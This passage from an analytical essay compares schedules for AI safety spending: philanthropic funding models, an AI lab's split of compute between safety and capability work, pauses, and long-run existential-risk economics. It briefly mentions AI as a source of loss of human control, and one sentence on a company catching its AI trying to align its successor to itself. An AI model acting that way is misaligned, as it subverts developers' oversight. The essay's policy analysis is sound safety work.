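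They cannot explain the gains of almost 40%. With a 2030 median, growth in capital and the chance of being too late nearly cancel out, so a dollar for research is worth only about 1.2 times as much in 2030 as in 2022. The formula would predict little gain from timing research, but two of the 2030 cases have the largest gains in the table. Influence explains some of this, but the main reason is probably the low level of spending under the 4% rule.

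### The fire alarm and Trammell's criticism

The model also has an optional "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows it is coming and can spend part of its remaining money. Spending 10% of the money over six months raises the score by 36%, and spending 20% over a year raises it by 56%. Both improvements are larger than the gain from choosing the best schedule rather than spending the returns. The alarm also raises the best spending rate beforehand, which Cook and Corlouer had not expected.

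Philip Trammell, the economist who later worked with Aschenbrenner on growth and existential risk, objected to this part of the model. He pointed out that the value of spending after the alarm, compared with before it, seems to depend on the units of money, though the choice of units should make no difference. The exponent for research is 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. If money is measured in millions of dollars, spending $400 million a year produces 4.5 times as much research before the alarm as after it. If it is measured in dollars, the ratio is 141. If it is measured in billions, the same spending produces more research after the alarm than before it.

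Trammell thought the model was broadly on the right track for someone who could allocate the whole AI safety budget. But he thought its mistakes were large enough to make the numbers unreliable, and advised anyone who built on it to check the details carefully. Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, so the error in how the model treats that spending does not affect them. He also said that counting in millions avoids the case where a smaller exponent gives more output. In a future version, he would remove the problem by using the same exponent before and after the alarm and multiplying the later output by a constant.

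The reply answers this criticism for the nine cases but not for the gains of 36% and 56%. The low exponent after the alarm is also open to question. Cook chose it, so that twice the money buys only 3.5% more research, because few people were expected to have the access needed to do useful work so late. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why buying AI labour during an intelligence explosion could be valuable. If a funder can do that, late money may buy much more research than Cook assumed, and a larger reserve would make sense.

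### A second model

Cook and Corlouer built a second model, in which the funder holds a stock of general capacity, such as skills, people and trust. The funder can let this capacity grow, by 40% a year at first and 20% later, or use some of it on immediate work, such as applying safety methods to current AI systems. The immediate work loses about 40% of its effect each year.

The funder should use 5 to 10% of its capacity each year on immediate work with a 2030 median, and at most about 3% with a 2040 or 2050 median. Cook and Corlouer say both models support higher spending. But the second model's results fit Ord's advice to build capacity first just as well, since unused capacity keeps growing.

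In every case, the heaviest use of capacity begins after the most likely date for AGI. Cook and Corlouer attribute this to capacity growing faster than the chance of AGI falls. One reader asked whether this counterintuitive result counts against the model. The result depends on growth of at least 20% a year for decades, which few movements have managed.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, AGI arrives on the same date however much the funder spends. Influence would be worth more if it could delay AGI, for instance through laws that slow AI development. Cook and Corlouer expect this simplification to matter little if AGI is close and more if it is far away.

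The model also assumes that AI progress and safety research don't affect each other, so it can account for AI research assistants only through prices that the user adjusts by hand. The exponents that determine how steeply returns diminish are also fixed. In 2022 funders lacked projects and people to assess them, which suggests that returns would diminish less steeply once funders had built up the field. The model therefore leaves out one reason to raise spending gradually.

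Cook and Corlouer think their model's most serious weakness is that it leaves out research paid for by anyone else. Relatedly, it assumes a single funder. Cook defended this simplification by saying that funders of work on AI risk share a goal, but that was easier to argue when Open Philanthropy provided about two-thirds of the money.

### Capital since October 2022

The model's starting capital of $4 billion for AI safety was soon out of date. It was based on a total of $32.3 billion, which included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after the paper appeared. Without his money, the starting capital falls to about $2 billion. On the paper's figures, that lowers the score by about 31%, roughly twice as much as the best timing could have added.

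The loss also undermines the 20% growth rate. Excluding Bankman-Fried's wealth, the movement's capital had grown from $10 billion to $15.3 billion, or about 6% a year. In the model, less capital and slower growth both lower the best spending rate, because the funder has to save for longer to reach the steep part of the curve.

Since then, AI companies have created far more wealth than FTX destroyed. Anthropic went public in autumn 2026. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

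In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, PierreChuzeville (2026) takes Nan Ransohoff's estimate that this wealth amounts to about $370 billion of philanthropic assets and asks how much of it could reach AI safety. If 1% did, that would be $3.7 billion, almost as much as the whole fund in the 2022 model. If 10% did, the total would be close to the $40 billion case, where the score more than doubles and the funder spends a much larger share of its capital each year.

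But most of this money is not yet available. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger estimates that new giving to all causes would be around $40 billion a year if donors spent 10% of their assets annually. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this is a projection, not a commitment, and depends on both companies listing.

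The value of the shares could also collapse. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. A 10% chance lowers the expected return by about four percentage points a year.

Another respondent thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding could be worth less if AI had stalled. Cook and Corlouer's main model cannot represent this link between investment returns and AI progress, because its capital grows at a rate set in advance, regardless of when AGI arrives. If AI shares tend to do well in the same futures where AGI comes soon, the link makes waiting less risky for a funder who holds them.

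### Spending and AGI forecasts since October 2022

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's spending at $409 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026, though the $1 billion is its allocation to catastrophic risks in general.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
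| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32m | about $138m |
| Total | about $570m | about $1,850m |

Some money appears twice because these funders also give to one another, and several of the 2026 figures are targets or guesses. Even so, spending in 2026 will probably exceed the most aggressive schedule of 2022, which was $1.4 billion a year (35% of $4 billion). Coefficient Giving's share of the listed total falls from 72% to 54%, so the assumption of a single funder is less accurate than it was.

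Nobody has published how much capital is behind this spending, so the percentage spent is unknown, but it has clearly risen for the largest donors. Cari Tuna, who funds Coefficient Giving with her husband Dustin Moskovitz, told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that they are approaching "a spend-down rate". A fund that spends down pays out more than its returns, as it would under most of the 2022 schedules. The 10% a year that Berger mentions for new AI wealth is also well above 4%, but below the 25 to 35% the model gives when AGI is about seven years away.

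A shortage of staff may now limit spending more than a shortage of money does. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that Coefficient Giving's grantmakers routinely say staff capacity limits how much they give. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, money that would otherwise usually go unspent for another year.

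This lowers the rate at which funders can usefully spend now, but it strengthens the case for early funding of whatever expands capacity. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so resources are worth more to them today than in two years. In Cook and Corlouer's equations, by contrast, a sudden tenfold increase in spending is no less efficient than a gradual one.

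Forecasts for AGI have also moved closer. In October 2022 the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040, about 17 years away, with a 25% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2072. In 2026 Ord's median was 12 years away and Kokotajlo's about four. Their definitions differ from the one on Metaculus, but either forecast would raise the best spending rate in most of the model's cases. A funder who began spending 4% of its capital a year in March 2026 would still hold 62% of the fund's value at Ord's median date and 85% at Kokotajlo's.

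Cook and Corlouer projected that funders would follow the 4% rule, but Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has since moved away from it. The gains of up to 39% over that rule therefore no longer apply to Coefficient Giving, though they could still apply to some donors of new AI wealth if those donors follow it.

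## Dividing an AI laboratory's compute: constant and changing safety shares

Cook and Corlouer's gains over the 4% rule came partly from spending more. Gan's model of an AI laboratory, published in November 2026, isolates the effect of timing better because every schedule has to meet the same budget, which is in compute rather than money. The laboratory either gives safety research a constant share of its compute or changes the share as its AI becomes more capable.

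### Three uses of compute and one budget

The model covers the period from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, during which the laboratory's compute grows eightfold. Most of the progress comes late. On a capability scale from 0 to 1, the laboratory passes 0.3 after about 12 months and 0.5 after 15.

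At full speed, 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. These shares are assumptions, but the safety share is not far from current practice. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026.

The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Half of the full-speed hazard builds up with time, because each month with a dangerous model in use is another chance for it to act against its developers. The other half comes with each gain in capability, however quickly the laboratory makes it. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−S). If safety research gets a share s of compute, S grows each month by

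0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5·√(s/0.05)).

The first 0.5 is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what the laboratory finds out by studying models already in use. The rest grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising that share from 5% to 20% doubles this second part, but speeds up learning overall by only 50%.

The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed is an input to the model. It comes from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *How to pace the US frontier* describes itself as highly uncertain and gives the number "for the sake of example". In the same example, a limit on each company's assessed risk lowers the chance to about 40%. Gan reads that 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research at 0.086 to match. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces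 hazard, so the productivity figure is fitted to one judgement about a different policy, the risk limit.

In the main comparison, the service budget limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months, or about 2.1 months of average service. No capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the laboratory.

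### How much a changing share gains

In the first case, capability research keeps its 50% of the compute, so every milestone arrives on its usual date and all extra safety compute comes from the share that would otherwise serve customers.

| Schedule | Safety share | Chance of catastrophe | Part of the best reduction found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75.00% | – |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 57.68% | 72% |
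| One switch | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.14% | 95% |
| Six segments | Six levels | 51.14% | 99% |
| Twelve segments | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.01% | 100% |

A constant safety share achieves 72% of the best risk reduction found, and changing the share once, at a well-chosen time, achieves 95%. Using twelve levels instead of two adds only 1.1 percentage points, so a laboratory or regulator that could change the share once would have little reason to try changing it eleven times.

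The switch comes when capability reaches 0.3, about 12 months in, so "front-loaded" here means a high safety share for the first two-thirds of the period. Total compute quadruples in that time, so safety compute does too, before dropping by four-fifths at the switch. Over the whole period, the switching schedule uses about 5% less safety compute than the constant share.

The changing share achieves more with less safety compute because little of the danger comes early. At full speed, only about 11% of the hazard falls in the first 12 months. By the time the share switches, the extra knowledge has cut all later hazard to 52% of its full-speed level. With a constant share, the figure is 69% at that point and falls to 57% only at the end.

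Under the model's equations, changing the safety share in the wrong order is worse than keeping it constant. If the laboratory keeps the share at 5% for the first 12 months and then uses the whole service budget to raise it, the share can rise to about 21%, and the chance of catastrophe is about 69%. That chance is 11 percentage points higher than with a constant share. A single switch in the right direction, from a higher share to a lower one, makes it 5.5 points lower than with a constant share.

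The twelve-segment schedule leaves 17% less cumulative hazard than the constant share whatever the starting risk. If full speed carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the constant share would leave a 16.3% risk and the changing share 13.8%. The fitted productivity matters more. If the 12-month pause would have cut the risk only to 50%, the gain from twelve segments would fall from 6.7 percentage points to 4.8. If the pause would have cut it to 30%, the gain would rise to 8.5 points.

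The changing schedules come from a numerical search, and Gan does not prove that they are the best possible. The search probably did not miss better ones of the same kind, though, because several starting points led to the same schedules and allowing 24 segments changed the risk by at most 0.06 points.

### The front-loading result in four steps

Gan derives the direction of the change from the conditions that any optimal schedule must meet. The result applies to safety compute relative to customer compute, at dates when neither is at a limit.

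The derivation begins with the value of one more unit of knowledge. As in the earlier discussion of lasting protection, this value is A(t), the hazard still ahead.

Next, as with money spent at different dates, the last bit of compute must do equally well in either use. Let σ be the productivity of safety research, and let v(t) be the value that customers get from a fixed share of compute at date t. Because safety research and customer services both have square-root returns, equal value at the margin means that

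safety share ÷ customer share ∝ (A(t)·σ/v(t))².

This is the earlier rule that spending should follow value for money, but with lost service in place of the money price. The exponent is 2 because η is one half.

The third step is to see how the ratio changes over time. Its growth rate is twice

(growth rate of σ) − λ/A − (growth rate of v),

where λ is the current hazard rate and λ/A is therefore the rate at which the remaining hazard runs out.

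If σ is constant, every remaining term is negative. The value v grows by at least 5.5% a month because compute doubles every six months, and improving models make it grow faster. The ratio of safety compute to customer compute should therefore fall by at least 10.5% a month.

In the first year, the main reason to reduce the safety share is that customers lose little by giving up compute at the start but more later on. By month 12, the hazard ahead has fallen by about 11%, but v has risen 2.7-fold because the same share now contains four times the compute and runs better models. The fall in the remaining hazard becomes a strong reason to cut back only in the last six months.

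That makes the result sensitive to how one values services. Gan cites estimates that demand for AI output responds only slightly more than proportionally to price, which suggests that extra service loses value much faster than a square root implies. Then v would barely grow, and there would be much less reason to front-load in the first year. The result also depends on the assumption that learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount. If learning from dedicated compute grew with the square root of the amount, the growth of compute would raise the value of both uses equally and would not affect the comparison.

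The result is also weaker if danger continues after the 18 months, because some danger always remains ahead. The ratio then falls more slowly, but it still falls if productivity is constant. Growth models favour later safety spending instead if they assume that richer societies value extra consumption less.

### What would reverse it

The best ratio rises over time only if

growth rate of σ > λ/A + growth rate of v.

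Safety research has to improve faster than the combined rates at which the remaining danger runs out and customer compute gains value. If research productivity rises with capability, it must grow by a factor of at least 3.16 over the period, and even that may not be enough. If the danger arrives as it does at full speed, a tenfold rise does not meet this condition at any date.

This standard is stricter than the one for a funder deciding whether to wait for better tools, because the funder loses nothing by holding the money. A laboratory that delays safety research has to take the compute from customers later, when they value it more. The median gain in value in METR's survey is well below the threshold, although Anthropic found much larger gains in experiments on narrow problems.

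Fading knowledge can help reverse the result. If productivity triples and half of the early knowledge becomes useless by the end, a rising ratio becomes possible. Of the 13 versions of safety research that Gan tests, only the one with fading knowledge allows this.

### Larger budgets and slower capability research

The laboratory could also take compute from capability research, which would delay that research. When capability research stops at the end of the period, its compute is released. If customers can use that compute at once, their share jumps from 45% to 95%, so they lose a lot with each month of delay. If they can't, their share stays at 45% and they lose little from the delay.

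Each cell gives the chance of catastrophe with the best constant shares, followed by the best twelve-segment schedule.

| Service budget | Research stays at 50% | Research may be cut, customers can use released compute | Research may be cut, customers cannot use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 57.7%, 51.0% | 57.7%, 51.0% | 54.8%, 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 40.9%, 36.0% | 40.8%, 33.9% | 34.1%, 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 31.2%, 30.0% | 27.9%, 21.1% | 20.0%, 14.5% |

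When research keeps its 50% of the compute, the gain from a changing safety share shrinks from 6.7 points at the smallest budget to 4.9 and then 1.2 as the budget grows. Safety research and customers divide the other half. The model requires customers to keep at least 1%, so safety can get at most 49%. At the largest budget, a constant schedule already gives safety 45.7% and customers 4.3%, which leaves very little room for a changing share to do better. Even a laboratory that kept safety at 49% for all 18 months would face a risk of about 29.6%.

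Once compute can also be taken from research, that ceiling disappears. If customers can use the released compute, the gain stays at 6.7 to 6.9 points across the three budgets but grows from 12% to 24% of the remaining risk. At the middle budget, the best changing schedule cuts research most at the start and restores it to 50% once capability reaches 0.15. No milestone arrives more than about a month late.

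An early cut to research compute is useful because it delays every later capability, giving safety knowledge more time to build up before each one. The extra delay comes while models are still weak. Constant shares cannot concentrate the delay in that period, because they take the same proportion of compute from research whether or not models are dangerous.

Tripling the smallest budget still lowers the risk far more than better timing does, but customers then lose over a third of their service.

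The assumed research share affects how far these results apply to real laboratories. According to the securities filing that Gan uses, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73% went to research, model development, internal use and free users. With a research share of 65% instead of 50%, a given cut in research causes less delay. If customers can't use the released compute, allowing such cuts at the 65% share improves the best twelve-segment schedule by 8.5 points at the main budget, compared with 0.9 in the baseline.

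### When to pause

A pause is the extreme case of shifting compute away from capability research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion paper that uses the same scenario, Gan (2026) works out when a pause does the most good.

During a pause the laboratory keeps its current model, so no hazard comes from capability gains, but the hazard that builds up with time continues. Let m be the safety knowledge gained in a month and w the monthly hazard of keeping the current model. If development later resumes exactly where it left off, a short pause reduces cumulative hazard by

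m·A − w

per month. At the start, with the usual 5% safety share, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. It becomes negative just before month 16, when the current model is dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

As its compute grows, the laboratory can easily resume capability research at the old pace. After 12 months it has four times as much compute, so a 12.5% share gives capability research as much as 50% used to. The laboratory can use the rest to serve customers or do more safety research.

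Waiting before the pause might be better, because stronger models could make safety research more productive and new knowledge would have less time to become outdated. But a later pause is better only if the extra protection it provides afterwards outweighs the protection lost between the two dates plus any increase in danger during the pause. The table applies this test to a 12-month pause that moves all capability research compute to safety.

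| Productivity at the end of the period | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk, starting at once | Fall in risk, best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Rising productivity and fading knowledge together make month 9 the best time to start the pause, though neither alone would make waiting worthwhile. Only a few per cent of the danger has passed by then. Research is about 22% more productive than at the start, and 57% of what it produces will last to the end, compared with half for research done at the start. Choosing the best month improves the result by only three points, and in this scenario the timing of the pause matters far less than whether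 to pause at all.

### Promising both low risk and little delay

Regulators might not be able to choose the pause that lowers total risk most. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals is a monthly ceiling on risk, such as 1% per company, and competition with a rival limits how much delay a country will accept. Gan asks whether a government can promise to stay within both limits before it knows how productive safety research will be.

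In the scenario, the ceiling is a combined hazard of about 0.049 a month for three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from just having the final model would be 57 times the ceiling. Lowering it to the ceiling takes a knowledge stock of ln 57, or about 4.05. With all compute in safety research, the stock grows by 0.236 a month, so this takes at least 17.2 months. A year's delay allows 30 months in all, so if the productivity of safety research is less than 57% of its fitted value, no schedule can meet both the hazard ceiling and the one-year limit on delay.

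One schedule that can keep them puts all compute into safety for a year and then repeats the normal development path, with all spare compute still going to safety. It works if productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value. At that level the chance of catastrophe is 8%, but customers get nothing for 30 months. If productivity is at least as high as the fitted value, a milder version is enough, in which the laboratory learns for 7.5 months and then gives 40% of its compute to safety and 39% to customers. At the fitted value, this also leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose 4.1% of five years' services. They lose only about 0.37% under the 11.5% budget in the main comparison, around one-eleventh as much, but that budget leaves a 51% risk.

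A ceiling can also force the laboratory to pause later. In the case with tripled productivity and half the early knowledge lost, a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month lets the laboratory keep both promises with a 12-month pause only if the pause starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause produces too little knowledge that will still protect the final models, and by month 15.8 the laboratory has already broken the ceiling.

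### The case for slowing down late

The AI Futures Project disagrees about when delay is most valuable. It has proposed that companies give at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to published safety research. But it warns that a constant limit on capability research causes most of its delay while AI is still fairly weak. It would prefer the delay to come later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and AI systems can help with safety research.

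The second reason relies on rising productivity, which, judging by the pause table, seems to change the answer only if knowledge also fades. The first reason is harder to assess with the model, in which a given gain in capability carries the same danger whether it takes a week or a year. As a result, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if the laboratory learns nothing, because it then has a larger stock of compute and passes through the dangerous levels faster. Gan accepts that this faster progress could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed. In that case, late slowdowns would be worth more than the model implies.

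The AI Futures Project would also like regulators to respond to events. In its view, a company that catches its AI trying to align the next model to itself should withdraw that model and wait until it has a remedy. A schedule fixed in advance, whether constant or changing, cannot allow for such responses.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next stage safe. This argument fits a world where most safety knowledge applies to only one generation of models. Losing half of that knowledge over the period barely changed the best date for a pause, but losing much more would favour spreading safety work out.

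In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In his view, current models are far more informative, and an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His argument implies that alignment work has already become much more productive, which is compatible with starting early in the period that Gan models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, lists five principles for legislation, including speed limits on self-improving AI.

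Practical difficulties may produce the opposite of a front-loaded schedule. The AI Futures Project recommends starting with a safety minimum of about 5% and raising it to perhaps 25% once auditors can tell that the compute is producing safety research without too much progress in capabilities. If this trial at 5% took up the first 12 months of rapid progress, the schedule would resemble the late one that left a 69% risk. The group wants trials to begin before rapid progress starts. Its members' median forecasts for when AI will fully automate coding range from 2027 to 2030, so there may be little time for a trial.

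## Risk that never ends: steady spending and long-run survival

Gan's model stops after 18 months, and in Cook and Corlouer's model money has no use once AGI arrives. Other dangers have no end date. In a thousand years, people will probably still know how to build nuclear weapons and engineer viruses, and even a small hazard adds up if it never goes away.

At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last 1,000 years, and its chance of lasting 10,000 years is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Halving the hazard doubles the expected survival time but raises the chance of reaching year 10,000 only to 0.7%. If the hazard starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% a year, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, which gives about a 90% chance that the catastrophe never happens.

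| Hazard rate | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| Constant at 0.05% | 61% | 0.7% | 0 |
| Falls from 0.1% towards a floor of 0.01% | 83% | 34% | 0 |
| 0.1% ÷ (1 + t/100) in year t | 79% | 63% | 0 |
| Falls from 0.1% by 1% a year | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the fourth row, the hazard also falls by 1% a year at first, but then the decline slows. By year 10,000 the hazard is only 0.001% a year, yet cumulative hazard still grows without limit. A hazard that falls in proportion to 1/t^κ gives a chance of indefinite survival only if κ is greater than 1.

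Survival "for ever" here excludes natural dangers such as asteroids. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of such dangers causing human extinction is less than one in 870,000 a year, so they matter little over 10,000 years.

### When steady spending is enough

Steady spending keeps the hazard constant if it has only a flow effect, but a stock effect can make the hazard fall. Suppose each year's spending adds 0.01 to a stock of protection S, and the hazard rate is 0.1% × e^(−S). If the protection lasts, the hazard falls by 1% a year, as in the last row of the table, and a steady schedule gives a 90% chance of surviving for ever.

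If the protection fades by 1% a year, S levels off at 1, where each year's spending only replaces what has been lost. The hazard settles at 0.037% a year, and catastrophe is again certain in the end. Steeply diminishing returns can also make catastrophe certain, even if the protection doesn't fade. If the hazard is inversely proportional to total spending so far, steady spending makes it fall like 1/t, which is slightly too slow to leave any chance of surviving forever.

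The choice between a steady and an optimised schedule usually changed the chance of surviving 20 years by a few percentage points, but it can determine whether the chance of surviving indefinitely is above zero.

### Safety at different dates is complementary

Suppose humanity faces two dangerous centuries and has a 50% chance of surviving each. Its chance of surviving both is then 25%. Making one century completely safe raises this to 50%, a gain of 25 points, while making both safe raises it to 100%, a gain of 75 points. Economists call the two improvements complements because each is worth more when the other happens too.

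The effect grows over longer periods. If the risk is 20% in every century, halving this century's risk saves humanity in 10% of cases. But humanity then lasts only five more centuries on average, so the expected gain is half a century. The gain is the same if the risk is 2% in every century, because halving this century's risk saves humanity in 1% of cases, for 50 centuries on average. But if the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, humanity lasts another 1,000 centuries on average once it survives this one, so the expected gain from halving this century's risk is 100 centuries.

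The case for urgent work on existential risk often relies on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will later fall to a very low level. If the hypothesis is false, a funder who reduces risk now mostly just delays catastrophe. If it is true, reducing risk now is extremely valuable, even though others have to make the later period safe.

### A funder who wants humanity to last

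A master's thesis considers a philanthropist who lives forever and wants to maximise humanity's expected lifetime. The philanthropist starts with a fund that earns risk-free interest and can lower the extinction rate at any moment by spending. The best plan is to spend nothing while the fund is below a threshold. Above the threshold, spending rises, and in the long run it grows by roughly the same amount each year.

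A simplified version shows where this pattern comes from. Suppose each $10 million of annual spending cuts the hazard rate by 63%, so that x such units reduce it from h to h·e^(−x). The funder earns interest at rate r and wants to maximise the chance of surviving for ever. As in the earlier formulas, the last present dollar must do equal good at every date, which requires

h·e^(−x(t)) ÷ e^(−rt) = constant, so x(t) = x(0) + rt.

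Spending therefore grows in a straight line. If the fund is worth B units, spending can start at rB − 1 units a year. With $1 billion and 5% interest, B is 100, so the funder spends $40 million in the first year and raises this by $0.5 million a year. With less than $200 million, rB − 1 is negative, so the funder waits. A fund of $100 million would take about 14 years to reach $200 million.

How much better is this than spending the interest, a steady $50 million a year? Suppose the hazard is 2% a year without spending.

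- Steady spending lowers the hazard to 0.0135% a year and holds it there. Humanity can expect to last about 7,400 years and has a 26% chance of reaching year 10,000.
- Rising spending lowers the hazard to 0.037% at first, and the hazard then falls by 5% a year. Humanity has a 99.3% chance of surviving for ever.

The steady schedule spends more for the first 20 years, and its cumulative hazard stays lower for about 50 years. A funder who cares only about the next half-century would therefore prefer it, although a plan that spent the whole fund in that time would be even better.

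These figures assume that enough spending can bring the hazard arbitrarily close to zero. If a hazard of 0.01% a year is beyond anyone's control, no schedule can give an expected lifetime of more than 10,000 years. Rising spending still gives more than 9,900 years, compared with about 4,300 for steady spending.

In the thesis's model, spending affects the extinction rate only at the moment it occurs. The author warns that this, along with other simplifications, probably biases the result towards giving later. A funder who could pay for lasting protection would have more reason to start early, since that protection would reduce the extinction rate in every later year.

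### Giving now or in a century

Dickens's 2020 model assumes the opposite, that protection is permanent. Each unit of spending halves the yearly risk from then on. A donor can spend a whole budget now or invest it for a century first. If the donor waits, humanity faces the full risk for that century but a lower risk afterwards than if the donor had spent now, because the budget has grown.

The two options are about equally good when the interest rate equals the yearly probability of extinction. For a small budget, this is the same as the earlier break-even rule for an uncertain date, except that extinction, rather than the arrival of AGI, makes unspent money useless.

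Dickens averaged published estimates of existential risk and got 0.23% a year. The highest estimate was 0.71%. Waiting is better than spending now if investments earn more, after inflation, than the annual risk. At 5% interest, a dollar grows to $148 in a century, and at a risk of 0.23% a year there is a 79% chance that someone will still be alive to spend it.

The danger here never ends, unlike the 20 years of danger in the earlier example, so the only drawback of waiting is the risk of not surviving until the money is spent. Dickens also found that waiting looks even better if life steadily improves, because more of the value then lies in the distant future.

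The same argument applies again a century later, so a donor who followed it would never give. After 200 years at 5%, $1 billion would grow to $22 trillion. Dickens accepts that the model fails once the fund owns a large share of the world's wealth. A far higher risk in the near future would also reverse the conclusion.

In another version, the protection lasts only a century. Giving now is then better more often, because even an enormous later gift can make only one century safe. Once the budget exceeds about 2.7 times the cost of halving the risk, giving now is always better. But donors who can spread the money over time do better than if they spend it all at once, as with flow effects in the earlier models.

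### A constant share of a growing economy

The money that matters most over centuries is probably not a philanthropist's. Whole societies decide how much safety to buy, and their resources grow. Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, shared a first model of this in 2019, and it became an Oxford working paper in 2020. Its hazard rate is

h = constant × C^ε ÷ G^β,

where C is the economy's total consumption and G is its total output of safety goods, such as pollution control and secure laboratories. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises risk, and β measures how strongly safety goods lower it. Totals matter here rather than amounts per person, because the danger from nuclear weapons, for example, depends on how many exist.

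Workers produce the two kinds of goods, and scientists improve the technology for each. Aschenbrenner first looks at a society that keeps the safety sector's share of workers and scientists constant. Both sectors then grow at the same rate, and the hazard rate grows at

(ε − β) × the growth rate of the economy.

If safety goods have the stronger effect on risk, so that β is larger than ε, spending a constant share of the economy on safety is enough to make indefinite survival possible. When the economy grows by 3% a year, a gap of one-third between β and ε makes the hazard fall by 1% a year, which gives the 90% chance of indefinite survival in the opening example. The share stays constant, but the amount of safety it buys grows as fast as the economy.

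If ε equals β, the hazard stays constant and catastrophe is eventually certain. If ε is larger by one-third, the hazard rises by 1% a year. If the hazard starts at 0.1% and rises at that rate, humanity has a 15% chance of surviving 300 years and practically none of surviving 500. Aschenbrenner describes ε − β as a measure of how fragile the world is.

When ε is moderately larger than β, a rising safety share can still save humanity. The share of workers and scientists who make consumption goods shrinks towards zero, but consumption per person keeps growing because better technology more than makes up for the smaller share. If ε is much larger than β and research brings rapidly diminishing returns, catastrophe may be unavoidable.

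*Book Review*, an online summary of the paper and the debate around it, includes the takeaway that constant and optimal spending over time make no difference to existential risk. This is the opposite of the paper's result, which is that in the moderate case, spending a constant share makes catastrophe certain, while the optimal schedule gives humanity a chance of avoiding it.

### How risk rises and then falls

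Trammell later joined Aschenbrenner to rewrite the model. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version, technology sets the most that society can consume, A, which grows at a constant rate g. Society consumes a fraction f of this and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous products. The hazard rate is

h = constant × A^α × f^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

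Because α is positive, better technology makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. With a constant safety share, the hazard in this model always rises, at the rate αg. To make the hazard fall, society has to reduce f by more than (α/β)·g a year. It can do this while still consuming more each year, because β is larger than α.

Their simulation uses α = 1, β = 2, technology growth of 2% a year and a current hazard rate of about 0.1%. With the same values, the next table shows what constant safety shares would achieve from today.

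| Share of potential consumption given up | Chance of surviving 100 years | 200 years | 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 7% | practically 0 |
| 10% | 77% | 11% | practically 0 |
| 50% | 92% | 51% | 0.7% |

Under the optimal policy, the chance of surviving for ever is about 65%. A society that permanently gave up half its consumption would be safer for the first century but would almost certainly not survive three centuries.

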